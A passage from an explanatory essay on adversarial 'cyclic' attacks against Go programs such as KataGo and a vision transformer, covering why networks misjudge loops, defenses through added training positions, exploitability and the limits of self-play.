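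The KataGo network that lost to the original cyclic adversary has 40 of these blocks, or 80 layers. Information could travel 80 points through them, and crossing a 19×19 board takes only 18, so the network is deep enough to combine information from the whole board. But it may not learn to do so correctly. A rule that passes signals from each stone to the next could work for nearly every group in normal games and still fail on a loop, for instance by counting the same liberty twice.

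A vision transformer, originally designed for images, divides the board into small patches. In *Vision Transformers for Computer Go* (2023), Sagri, Cazenave and colleagues explain that such a network tries to capture the relationships between different parts of an image. It does this through self-attention, which lets every patch take information directly from every other patch. For each patch $j$, the network computes a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, which are all lists of numbers. The output for patch $i$ is then

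$$y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. Patch $i$ takes the most information from the patches whose keys best match its query, however far away they are.

Tseng and colleagues' network padded a full-sized board to 20×20 and divided it into 100 patches of two by two points. Stones on opposite sides of a loop could affect each other in the first layer. The final network had 16 layers and kept KataGo's inputs and output layers. If KataGo misjudged loops because of local processing, this network should have done much better.

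### A transformer trained from scratch

Earlier Go transformers had learned from games played by humans or by convolutional programs. A transformer trained on a convolutional program's games might copy its blind spots, so Tseng and colleagues trained theirs only on games played by their own transformers. They started with a four-layer network, followed by networks with eight and then 16 layers. Each larger network first learned from the smaller networks' games and then played its own.

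The researchers estimate that training would have taken 563 V100 GPU-days with an efficient number format, or 2.6% of their estimate for the original KataGo victim. It actually took 1,247 GPU-days because they used a slower format by mistake.

The transformer needs a lot of search to play at the level of the best humans. With 32,768 visits per move, it is about 1,125 Elo points stronger than the original KataGo victim playing without search. That puts its estimated rating at 3,863, just below 3,877, the highest rating any human had reached. With 65,536 visits, the estimate rises to 3,974.

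Its results against people roughly support these estimates. A version with 65,536 visits played 1,000 ranked games on KGS and reached ninth place on the server. Most of its opponents were humans, and it usually gave them a handicap of one to six stones. Tseng and colleagues estimated a lower rating for this version, 3,848, because it ran 64 search threads in parallel.

The same version also played three games against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang (7-dan) by 12 points in a game with 90 minutes per player. It then played two fast games against Ryan Li (4-dan), with five minutes per player plus overtime, losing the first and winning the second by four points. According to the project page *Vision transformer*, Li took an early lead in the first game with the Flying Dagger opening and agreed to avoid it in the second. KataGo had been weak in the same opening, but Tseng and colleagues did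 not have the positions that fixed the weakness.

Three games are too few to distinguish a strong professional from a superhuman player, so the evidence that the transformer reaches top-human level comes mostly from its games against KataGo networks. Its loss to the Flying Dagger also shows that it had at least one gap that ordinary professional preparation could expose.

### Loops still work

The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against this transformer at 512 visits, although it had never trained against a transformer. The transformer is well below its full strength at that setting, but a beginner would normally still have no chance against it. In the sample games, the adversary wins by 86.5 to 130.5 points and loses by more than 260, the same pattern as in its games against KataGo.

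Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer. It won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, although in training the transformer had used no more than 2,048. The extra training took an estimated 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the compute used to train the transformer. That is a much larger share than in most of the attacks on KataGo, mainly because the transformer had so little training.

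The new adversary tends to fill the board and build its loop near the centre. In one game described on *Vision transformer*, it claimed the centre at move 17 and had a complete inner group by move 49. The transformer finished the loop around that group at move 248. At move 255, the transformer captured the inner group, which is how a human would normally stop the attack. The adversary then set up another group in the empty space. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the loop, and it lost those stones at move 335.

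Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits without a computer's help. Tseng and colleagues describe this as easier than any of Pelrine's attacks on the defended KataGo networks. As in the big attack, Pelrine gave the surrounding stones plenty of liberties.

To check whether the new attack relied on some peculiarity of transformers, the researchers trained a ten-block convolutional network with similar settings. This network had never faced the new adversary, but it was also highly vulnerable to it. The two networks probably misjudge loops for the same reason, since it would be a strange coincidence for one strategy to exploit two different flaws.

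The weakness appeared early in both networks' training. Over the course of training, both became stronger at ordinary Go and more vulnerable to the original adversary. Each time the researchers switched to a larger transformer, vulnerability dropped at first because the new network started with random weights, then rose quickly as the network learned from earlier games.

The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength. But with only one training run of each kind, it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the design.

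### Would a deeper transformer do better?

The transformer had little or no advantage over the original KataGo on 13×13 boards. The retrained adversary still beat it often at that size with 512 visits, and the original KataGo was vulnerable on boards down to 12×12. This counts against the explanation that sixteen layers are too few to analyse loops across a whole board, because a smaller board has less to analyse.

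The researchers also constructed an 11×11 position with a loop, in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7%, which suggests that the loop caused the error. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the original position correctly, giving White 6.5%.

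These results rule out convolutional networks as the only reason Go programs misjudge loops. They also make it unlikely that a few more layers would solve the problem. A much deeper transformer might still do better, as Tseng and colleagues acknowledge, and so might a different design. They see AlphaZero-style self-play as a likely remaining cause, but the weakness could also come from deep learning more generally.

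### Combining both designs

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes one such alternative, ResTNet, a network that alternates between convolutional residual blocks and transformer blocks. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it because they reasoned that a Go program needs both local patterns and information from the whole board.

Their tests on 9×9 boards support this. They trained several six-block networks by self-play and tested each against four KataGo networks. The purely convolutional network won 54.6% of games and the purely transformer-based one won 39.9%. The best mixture, which repeated a pattern of two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block, won 60.8%.

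For 19×19 boards, researchers compared a hybrid of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks with a network of ten convolutional blocks. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human players instead of using self-play. They then tested both networks on loops and ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board. The outcome can depend on a single stone in the far corner, so ladders also test whether a network can use distant information.

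| Test | Convolutional | Hybrid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean squared error in judging loops | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the cyclic adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Ladders predicted correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Games won against four KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

The first row measures how well each network predicted who would own the stones in 24 games with loops, which Wang and colleagues had published. A prediction of 1 means that Black will certainly own a point, and −1 means that White will. A wrong prediction of 1 or −1 has a squared error of 4, while a prediction of 0, which favours neither side, has an error of 1. The hybrid's average error of 1.07 is no better than always predicting 0. That average could come from a mixture of good and bad predictions. For example, if the hybrid had predicted only 1 or −1, it would have been right about 73% of the time.

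For the second row, each network played the cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained loops. The hybrid lost about a third as often as the convolutional network. But each network's 720 games started from only 24 positions, so the published margins of error of about three percentage points are a poor guide to how the networks would do with other loops.

Ju and colleagues also did not report training a new adversary against the hybrid. Such a test matters because the pure transformer also lost few games to the original adversary, but lost most of its games to the retrained one. The transformer's 2.5% loss rate against the original adversary can't be compared directly with the hybrid's 23.9%, since the transformer's games began from an empty board. The hybrid's results show that a network's design affects how well it judges familiar loops, but they don't show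 whether an attacker could find other loops that work.

The convolutional network in this comparison learned entirely from human games, yet its average error on loops was much larger than that of a neutral prediction. This is also a reason not to blame self-play alone.

### KataGo adopts transformers

In early July 2026, the top-rated network on KataGo's public training site was still convolutional. Later that summer, the project released a new design based on transformers, according to *Transformers are here* by AI Sensei, an online service that uses KataGo to analyse games. AI Sensei says its analysis became significantly stronger at essentially the same speed. Tseng and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, had been weaker than convolutional networks that used the same amount of computing per move.

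AI Sensei also reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. The company sells the analysis, and its claim is about general playing strength, so it doesn't settle whether the networks judge loops correctly. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was strong enough to beat professionals and still lost to cyclic attacks.

Testing the transformers against the old adversaries would not show whether the type of network matters. If the transformers learned from the same positions with loop-shaped groups as KataGo's convolutional networks, they might resist those attacks because of that training rather than their design. A more informative test would train a transformer and a convolutional network on the same games, then train new adversaries against each and compare how much computation the attacks needed.

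## Is the cause missing experience or a failure to generalise from it?

Convolutional networks and transformers both misjudge loops, so the cause is probably something they share, such as the training data. Large loops are rare in games between strong players of any kind, and KataGo may have trained on too few to learn how to judge them. Or it may have learned a way of judging groups that works almost everywhere but fails when a group closes on itself. David Wu has argued for both explanations.

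If KataGo only lacks examples, training it on more loops of stones should fix the problem. If it has instead learned a faulty method, new examples will help only a little until they force the network to replace that method.

### How rare are loops?

Wu estimates that large loops come up in fewer than 0.1% of normal games. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu adds that a notable case appears in top professional play only every few years and is usually news.

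Fights over loops also come in many varieties. The loop can have a large eye, a small one or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and the loop's stones can be solidly or loosely connected. The loop's owner may be racing to capture an outside group, trying to make eyes, or both. These four properties, all from Wu's list, allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations. If we also distinguish four liberty counts each for the loop, the group inside it and the stones around it, there are 54 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 3,456.

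Suppose, for illustration, that one self-play game in 100,000 contains a loop fight, and that there are 1,000 varieties of loop fight. The 56.6 million games used to train the attacked network would then include 566 loop fights, fewer than one per variety. Even if all varieties were equally common, more than half would probably never appear.

The result depends heavily on how often loops occur in self-play. At one game in 1,000, the upper end of Wu's estimate, there would be about 57 games for each variety, and a lack of examples would be a less convincing explanation. Wu has some indirect evidence for a lower rate. Adding loop positions to a few tenths of a percent of games quickly had a large effect, which suggests that loops had been much rarer than that. Nobody seems to have published a count of loops in KataGo's self-play games.

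Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because almost every position in Go is new. At 200 moves per game, 56.6 million games contain about 11 billion positions, a tiny fraction of all possible positions. KataGo can play well only because what it learns from some positions carries over to others. Ordinary capturing races also vary enormously, and some are hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. According to Wu, self-play explores these races reasonably well, but the skill KataGo gains from them doesn't carry over well enough to loops.

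Other unfamiliar situations cause less trouble. In Mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. Wang and colleagues note that Go programs usually get no training against this strategy, yet it beats them only occasionally. Over a long game, the program will probably find a good move that also breaks the symmetry, so ordinary skill is usually enough even without relevant experience.

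### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu attributes the failure of ordinary skill on loops to how the network judges whether a group is safe. Posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu describes a simplified version of the method a network might learn. It starts anywhere on a group and follows the stones in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. This works if the stones branch but never rejoin. A large loop has no end, so the method keeps going round and counts the same liberties again.

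A convolutional network could do this by passing running totals from stone to stone, one step per layer. Number the stones in a row from left to right, and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$. After $t$ steps, the total that arrives at stone $i$ from the left is

$$r_i^{(t)}=\ell_{i-1}+r_{i-1}^{(t-1)},\qquad r_i^{(0)}=0.$$

Another total arrives from the right in the same way, and the final count is the sum of both totals and the stone's own liberties. (This leaves out the correction needed when one liberty touches several stones.)

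In a row of 20 stones with four liberties in all, the totals stop growing once they include everything up to the ends of the row, and every stone gets the correct count of four. If the stones form a ring instead, still with four liberties, and the method runs for 40 steps, each total goes round the ring twice and reaches eight, so a stone with no liberties of its own gets a count of 16. The group then looks extremely safe, although the opponent could capture it in four moves.

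To avoid this mistake, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu compares two possible definitions of a group's liberties. The correct one is the number of different empty points next to the group:

$$L(G)=\Big|\bigcup_{s\in G}E(s)\Big|,$$

where $E(s)$ is the set of empty points next to stone $s$. The other is a running sum along the stones, with a correction for points that touch the group from several sides. The correct definition is mathematically simpler, but the running sum is easier to compute because it needs less memory. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code that follows connected points but forget to record which ones it has visited. The code may work on every branching shape and then go round a loop forever.

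Small loops should not cause this problem. A ring of stones around a single empty point is extremely common, and a few layers of the network are enough to cover the whole shape.

Training would put little pressure on the network to learn the harder method. lightvector estimates that the faulty method works on more than 99.9% of natural data, and some of the loops it overrates are safe anyway, partly because of false eyes. A false eye looks like an eye, but its owner will eventually have to fill it to keep the surrounding stones connected. In a loop, those stones can also be connected around the rest of the loop, so two false eyes may be enough to keep the group alive.

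Wang and colleagues explain that a hand-written algorithm gives KataGo's network liberty counts as part of its input, so the network doesn't need to count them itself. The error is therefore more likely to involve something harder to calculate than liberties. Wu points out that strong players care about how many moves a capture would realistically take, including any preparatory moves, and this can differ from the number of liberties.

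Wu also suspects that the network counts eyes more than once, which could explain why KataGo is so confident. In ordinary games, a group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, while a group with many liberties and no eyes can still die. Counting one eye twice would therefore make a group in danger look completely safe.

Before anyone had tested a transformer, Wu was more than 70% confident that the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data was the main reason for the failure, even if some of the details were wrong. A transformer later made similar mistakes, although self-attention doesn't need to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. This weakens the case that passing totals this way causes the failure, but both kinds of network may still learn an easy rule for judging groups that happens to fail on loops.

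### Changing one stone

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questions whether double counting could be the whole explanation, since KataGo can solve other problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied with edited positions in which the surrounding group no longer formed a loop but the inner group was still trapped. KataGo consistently misjudged the positions with a loop and judged the edited ones correctly. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the loop. This is good evidence that the loop causes the error, rather than the trapped group or the liberties inside.

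Wang and colleagues used similar edits to see where in the network the judgement changed. They prepared four pairs of positions:

| Source of the position | Loop in the first version | Loop in the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Complete, about to die | Broken |
| A researcher's game against KataGo | Complete, about to die | Broken |
| Based on one of the adversary's games | Complete, alive | One stone short |
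| Based on the same game | Already broken | Still broken |

The edits swapped the colours of one or two stones or moved a stone by one point. In the first three pairs, they broke or opened the loop without changing who was winning, which groups were alive or what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions in each of the first two pairs very differently. The fourth pair was a control, with an edit unrelated to a loop.

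Each layer of the attacked network produces 256 maps of the board, called channels. Wang and colleagues recorded one layer from each of the network's blocks and compared the numbers in these maps, without using search. When they broke a loop, the 25th recorded layer changed fairly little, but two or three channels in the 26th, a little over halfway through the network, changed strongly across the whole board. The same channels changed less when the loop was alive and showed nothing unusual in the control pair.

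The researchers also compared the attacked network with eight earlier and later versions. The two latest had trained on positions with loops, and differed from the attacked network much more than the others did. On the position from the researcher's game, the largest changes in layer 26 were in the same channels that changed when the researchers broke the loop. In this respect, the extra training made the network process a loop more like an ordinary group.

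These results are correlational, so they don't show that the channels cause the mistake. The latest network began to differ clearly from the attacked one at around layer 16, and the difference was larger by layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that the changes in layer 26 may be a result of the problem, not its source.

The channels might, for example, carry the network's overall estimate of who is winning. Breaking a dead loop changes that estimate, and so does training on loops, while the edit in the control pair should hardly affect it. This would also explain why the channels changed across the entire board, and it fits with the sign of their values depending on whose turn it was. So the same results could come from channels that detect loops or from channels that only reflect the overall estimate.

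A better test would change the channels directly. Researchers could run the network on a position with a loop, replace the values in these channels with those from the version where the loop is broken, and see whether the evaluation became correct. This would only show which parts of the network matter. To test whether the network double counts, they could vary the number of eyes or liberties on the loop and look for an internal count that rises by a multiple of the real change.

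A researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network mentions in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that one group had looked into liberty counting but didn't get very far. The researcher expected that a rough explanation of the cyclic attack would not be very hard to find, but no later study of a Go network seems to have identified the mechanism.

### Why KataGo makes the gift

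The gift attack may work for a similar reason, although it doesn't involve a loop. KataGo gives away two stones in a shape that comes up fairly often in normal games. The shape is usually harmless because the moves come in a different order and the superko rule has no effect. In rare cases, the rule stops KataGo from recapturing, which lets the opponent save a dead group.

Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions stayed the same when the superko rule changed. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule almost never affects the right move, and the network hasn't learned that it matters in this shape with this order of moves.

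An invented example shows how little training might gain from learning the exception. Suppose the shape appears 1,000 times, and superko turns a win into a loss once. A network that ignores the rule and always predicts a 95% chance of winning is wrong only in that one case. Correcting its prediction there to 5% would reduce the value term of the training loss by

$$\frac{-\log 0.05+\log 0.95}{1000}\approx 0.003$$

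per position with the shape. Most training positions don't contain the shape at all, so the average gain over the whole training set would be much smaller.

The network's input marks forbidden moves only for the current position, so the marks don't help here. When KataGo chooses whether to offer the stones, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away and isn't marked yet. The network would have to predict from the shape and the rule that the recapture will be forbidden.

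Whether this is a coverage gap depends on how we define the situation. KataGo has plenty of experience with the shape, but very little with cases where the superko rule makes it dangerous. The network has to learn that two situations that look identical are different. With loops, it has to do almost the opposite and learn that a familiar rule about capture still applies to an unusual group.

### Earlier weaknesses and how developers fixed them

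Go programs had known weaknesses before these attacks, and not all of them came from a lack of examples. Ladders are one of the first tactics beginners learn, and both players usually have only one sensible move at each step. Yet Wang and colleagues report that many programs misjudge whether a ladder will work, sometimes even with thousands of search steps per move. Ladders are not rare in training, so the networks must have trouble learning the general rule, perhaps because a stone on the far side of the board can decide whether a ladder works.

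KataGo uses a separate program to read ladders and adds the results to the network's input. In earlier experiments, Wu noticed that a network with this information became less willing to explore the rare positions where a player should chase a ladder that doesn't work because the chase helps capture something elsewhere. Wu accepted this drawback because ordinary ladders are far more common.

Programs also sometimes fail to detect that a very large group is about to run out of liberties, even when an intermediate human player would see it. The liberty counts in KataGo's input reduce this problem. Like the ladder reader, they give the network part of the answer directly, so it doesn't have to learn a general method from its games.

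The Flying Dagger opening is closer to a lack of experience, because some variations require unusual moves that self-play rarely explores. Adding positions worked better here than it did for loops, probably because an opening sequence starts from nearly the same position every time, so a large collection can include most of the important variations. A loop can form in many places and shapes, next to many different groups.

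Wang and colleagues constructed a board that shows another kind of failure. Black needs to connect several separate columns of stones to surround a large white group. If White plays between two columns, Black should connect them immediately; otherwise, Black can connect any two that are still apart. Eventually all the columns form one wall, and Black captures the white group and wins.

When KataGo plays both sides from this position, it loses 40% of the games as Black. The strategy is simple, but if Black misses one reply, White can fill both gaps between two columns. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo fails because it has to get every reply right over a long sequence. For example, if Black needed 20 correct replies, an error rate of 2.5% per reply would make it lose about 40% of the games.

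The position looks nothing like positions in normal games, so KataGo had little chance to learn it. But the principle is familiar, since a bamboo joint works the same way. KataGo seems to apply the principle less reliably here, but it is hard to tell how much of this is because the position is unfamiliar and how much is because the long sequence of replies gives it many small chances to go wrong.

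### Learning from added examples

The pass attack is a clearer test of whether a network can learn unusual positions at all. Just before the end of the 250 sampled games, KataGo's prediction of the final score was typically off by about 223 points, while the adversary's much smaller network was typically off by less than two. These figures are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Wang and colleagues report. They conclude that neural networks are capable of predicting these outcomes, and suggest that KataGo fails because the games differ so much from its self-play.

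The adversary's network trained on tens of thousands of games against KataGo, many of which presumably ended this way. Its accuracy therefore shows what a network can learn with the right experience, but not how many examples KataGo would need. It also doesn't settle the question for loops, because the cyclic adversary may sometimes misjudge them too.

The best evidence on loops comes from the defenses. Even initially, when only 0.08% of self-play games started from positions with loops, there were about 800 such games per million. At the hypothetical natural rate of one in 100,000, there would have been ten. This extra experience almost eliminated losses to the original adversary, so KataGo's network can learn to handle at least some loops. But newly trained adversaries still found other loops that worked against it.

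What the victims learned only partly carried over to new versions of the attack. The victim from the nine rounds of attack and defense became much more resistant to the continuous adversary, which it had never faced. But new loops still worked, which should not have happened if a single faulty counting method had caused every mistake and training had replaced it with a correct one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the learning did not generalise smoothly from one version of the attack to another.

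The network may have kept its faulty method and learned corrections for the kinds of loops it had seen. It would then rate a group as safe unless the group resembled a known danger. Alternatively, training may have repaired the method, but only for some combinations of eyes, liberties and surrounding groups. The measurements of layer 26 can't distinguish these possibilities, since either change could make the network's internal representation of a familiar loop more like that of an ordinary group. Testing the later network's channels on the larger loops of the big adversary would be more informative.

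A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that the problem could also be forgetting. A network that can't recognise loops in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, then forget this as it learned to avoid them in the next, and so on indefinitely. The nine rounds don't support that idea, because each victim continued to beat the earlier adversaries. However, this was an easy test of memory, since those adversaries' games were still in the training data.

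Tseng and colleagues' transformer and comparison network became more vulnerable to loops as they grew stronger, which suggests that missing experience is not the only cause. If the networks had only failed to learn about loops, their evaluation of loops might have stayed about as poor as it was at the beginning. They may have learned a rule for recognising safe groups and applied it to loops as well. Another explanation is that the adversary had trained against strong opponents and was better at exploiting their style of play.

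Loops were probably a coverage gap before December 2022, when KataGo's training included very few of them and it did not learn to evaluate them. The term is less accurate for the defended networks, which trained on many loops and still failed on others. Those failures would be coverage gaps if every variety of loop counted as a separate situation, but so would almost any mistake in Go, because almost every position is new. If all loops are one situation, as they are for a person who understands the attack, the remaining failures are failures to generalise.

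More varied data might still help. In reply to lightvector, another forum user suggested also training KataGo on toroidal Go, where the edges of the board wrap around and loops are more common. Loops would then arise through ordinary play, without an expert choosing them or an adversary finding them first. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a network could learn to judge loops correctly on the wrapped board but still misjudge them on a normal one.

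## Should self-play have found these strategies by itself?

KataGo's training games contained few loops because KataGo generated them by playing itself. Mathematicians have proved that some forms of self-play lead to a strategy nobody can exploit, but KataGo's training differs from those forms in important ways. It could therefore miss a strategy that easily beats KataGo, even though the opponent in every training game was trying to win.

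### How exploitable is KataGo?

As before, the exploitability of a strategy $\pi$ is $\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\pi)-v^*$, its best possible opponent's average result minus the result of perfect play. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and each player takes Black in half of the games. If perfect play gives Black an average result of $b$, it gives White $1-b$, so the value averaged over colours is

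$$v^*=\tfrac12\big(b+(1-b)\big)=0.5.$$

The cyclic adversary won just over 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least $0.97-0.5=0.47$.

The maximum exploitability is 0.5, which is that of a player who always resigns. By this measure, KataGo is almost as bad as that player, although it beats every human. Exploitability depends only on the opponent that does best against a program, so it can be very high even for a program that wins nearly all its ordinary games.

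When KataGo searched with ten million visits, the adversary won 72% of its games, which lowers the bound to 0.22. This doesn't prove that KataGo became less exploitable, since a different adversary might do better against that much search.

### Fictitious play and cycling

In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, two strategies with zero exploitability form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium, which was a reason to hope that KataGo would be hard to exploit.

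The classic version is fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. In each round, the player finds a best response to the average of all the strategies used so far, then adds it to the average:

$$\sigma_{t+1}\in\arg\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\bar\pi_t),\qquad \bar\pi_t=\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\sigma_k.$$

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. If a draw counts as half a win, the value of the game is again 0.5. A program that trains only against its latest version might start with rock, switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the previous one every time, but all of them have an exploitability of 0.5.

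Fictitious play also starts with rock and switches to paper, but it then plays paper again, because paper is still the best response to a mixture of rock and paper. If it switches whenever two choices are equally good, it next plays scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. The totals for the three choices never differ by more than two, so the average approaches one third of each. After $t$ rounds its exploitability is $0.5/t$, or 0.005 after 100 rounds.

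Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain that ordinary self-play relies on transitivity, which means that a program that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier versions. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a rating, and the result depends only on the difference between ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others. Self-play makes steady progress in the transitive part, but in the cyclic part it can keep producing programs that beat their predecessors without getting stronger overall.

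KataGo trains on a window of recent games rather than only the latest ones, which gives it some protection against cycling, but both sides in each of those games use the same network. The bigger difference from fictitious play is that the proof of convergence assumes an exact best response in every round. Finding even an approximate best response to KataGo took more than 2,000 GPU-days. KataGo's own training makes many small improvements to the way it already plays and never tries to find a best response.

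### Does skill remove the cycles?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, give a reason to think that cycles shouldn't trouble a program as strong as KataGo. They picture a game like Go as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling among players of similar skill. The top is widest among mediocre players and narrows towards the best, who win mostly through skill and less through a style that suits a particular opponent.

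They prove that the wide part is extremely wide by constructing a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ Go strategies. Each player first uses one half of the board to send a code. The 180 points on that half can be filled in $180!$ different orders, enough to encode more than 1,000 bits, so each player can send a number that identifies its strategy. Both players then look up in a fixed table which of the two strategies should win, and the player with the other strategy resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. These strategies are terrible at Go, so the proof doesn't apply to strong players.

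The evidence that cycles shrink among the strongest players comes from experiments on small games. For each game, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players by varying the amount of search and the random seed, including some players that tried to lose. The Go experiment used a 3×3 board. Cycling was greatest among players of medium strength, but even the strongest players on the 3×3 board formed some cycles.

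Wang and colleagues see their result as evidence against the claim, because the adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. If each of these wins is almost certain, a player choosing among the three styles would, at equilibrium, use each about equally often, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the simplest version of the theory, each player at a higher level beats everyone at a lower level, so KataGo and an amateur would have to be at the same level.

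A weaker version of the theory could still be right. Nobody can exploit a perfect player, so the spinning top has to narrow somewhere, and KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its results against humans suggest. The experiments were also unlikely to reveal this problem, since none of the sampled players had trained to beat a particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training can find very weak strategies that still beat the opponents it was given, and argue that such cycles may affect learning algorithms much more than they affect people.

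### Positions that self-play does not reach

Players need to be unpredictable in rock-paper-scissors because they move at the same time, and in poker because they can't see each other's cards. In Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, so a perfect player can always play the same move in the same position. In principle, one could find that move by working backwards from the end of the game. Cycles in Go therefore exist only among players who make mistakes, and KataGo could become unexploitable without randomness if it had a good enough reply to everything an opponent might do.

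With 200 options per turn and three moves by each player, there are $200^6$, or 64 trillion, possible sequences. Fixing one player's strategy rules out most of them, but the opponent can still choose among $200^3$, or eight million, sequences. Self-play mostly explores those in which KataGo also rates the opponent's moves highly.

A small game tree shows how this can leave a mistake in place. KataGo plays Black. White can make an ordinary move or a strange one, which gives up points but prepares a capture:

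| White's first move | Black's reply | White's next move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any | Any | Each side wins half the time |
| Strange | Defend | Any | Black wins |
| Strange | Play elsewhere | Capture | White wins |
| Strange | Play elsewhere | Anything else | Black wins |

A perfect Black player would always defend and win, so the strange move really is bad. But suppose the network always plays elsewhere as Black because it doesn't recognise the danger. It also plays White in self-play, and there it rarely notices the capture. If White makes the strange move with probability $x$ and follows it with the capture with probability $c$, White's chance of winning is

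$$W=\frac{1-x}{2}+xc.$$

Small changes in $x$ and $c$ affect this chance at the rates

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x}=c-\frac12,\qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial c}=x.$$

If $c$ is 1%, playing the strange move more often makes White win less, so training makes the move rarer. As $x$ falls, White also gains less from learning the capture. Yet White would win every game by always making the strange move and always capturing. White has to learn both together because self-play rewards neither on its own.

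Game theorists call this a local equilibrium, because no small change helps either player, though a large one would. Gleave and colleagues mentioned it as a known risk of self-play when they attacked the simulated robots. Tseng and colleagues suspect something similar happened in Go. They think that playing only against an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration.

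More training games of the same kind don't correct Black's evaluation either. If White makes the strange move in 0.1% of a million games, Black faces the position about 1,000 times and wins about 990 of those games. The value head learns that Black has a 99% chance of winning, which is accurate when both sides play like KataGo, but the chance is zero against someone who knows about the capture. Ten million games would only make the 99% estimate more precise.

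The tree leaves out search, which would immediately find a capture this simple. In Go, the capture can take many moves that the network rates as unpromising, so search often misses it. The cyclic adversary got past the local equilibrium partly because it started training against an early KataGo checkpoint. That checkpoint miscounted liberties in many kinds of positions, so even sloppy traps worked often enough for training to improve them.

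KataGo's training includes games between unequal sides, but these don't cover strategies like the cyclic adversary's. A developer's post in the forum thread *KataGo new run* (2020) explains that the weaker side in its handicap games just gets fewer playouts and still tries to play its best moves. The cyclic adversary gives up most of the board to prepare one capture, and KataGo had little reason to try that against itself.

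### Starting from more varied positions

The simplest remedy is to start self-play games from unusual positions. KataGo did some of this from the beginning. In its original training on a full-sized board, it chose about the first 14 moves at random, in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. In 5% of games, it also branched off after an average of about nine moves. It picked between three and ten candidate moves at random, evaluated each with the network, and played the best one. It also tried an alternative move at 2.5% of positions throughout the game.

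Most of this variety comes early in the game or lasts only a move or two. The cyclic adversary can spend more than a hundred moves surrounding a loop, and random deviations are very unlikely to produce such a long sequence. Researchers have tested two ways of adding variety against trained adversaries in full-sized Go. The network that first lost to these adversaries had been trained with KataGo's randomisation. Later networks, which also started some training games from positions with loops, lost to new adversaries. KataGo's release note *Distributed Training* describes a later fix for a fault that the developers believed was limiting the diversity of self-play games. They expected the fix to help mainly on small boards.

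Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, went further with a method called Go-Exploit, which starts many of its self-play games from an archive of earlier positions. Some versions archive positions that occurred in games, while others archive positions that the search examined, including many that the program never reached. The second kind should help more with the problem in the small tree, because it lets training continue from moves the program considered and rejected.

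On 9×9 boards, the versions of Go-Exploit won 64% to 67% of their games against standard AlphaZero at the end of training. They also predicted the winner more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.214 to 0.241 in games from an empty board, compared with 0.293 for AlphaZero. But Trudeau and Bowling measured each program's error on its own self-play games, so a mistake that both sides made would not count as an error.

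A newer method chooses the starting positions more carefully. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, restart games from positions that the program seems to have misjudged. They give each position $s_t$ a regret, which is the average squared error of the program's evaluations from there to the end of the game:

$$R(s_t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\big(V(s_i)-z\big)^2.$$

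Here $V(s_i)$ is the value the search gave to the move it chose at position $s_i$, $z$ is the result, and $T$ marks the end of the game. A second network output learns to identify high-regret positions, including ones that appeared only in the search.

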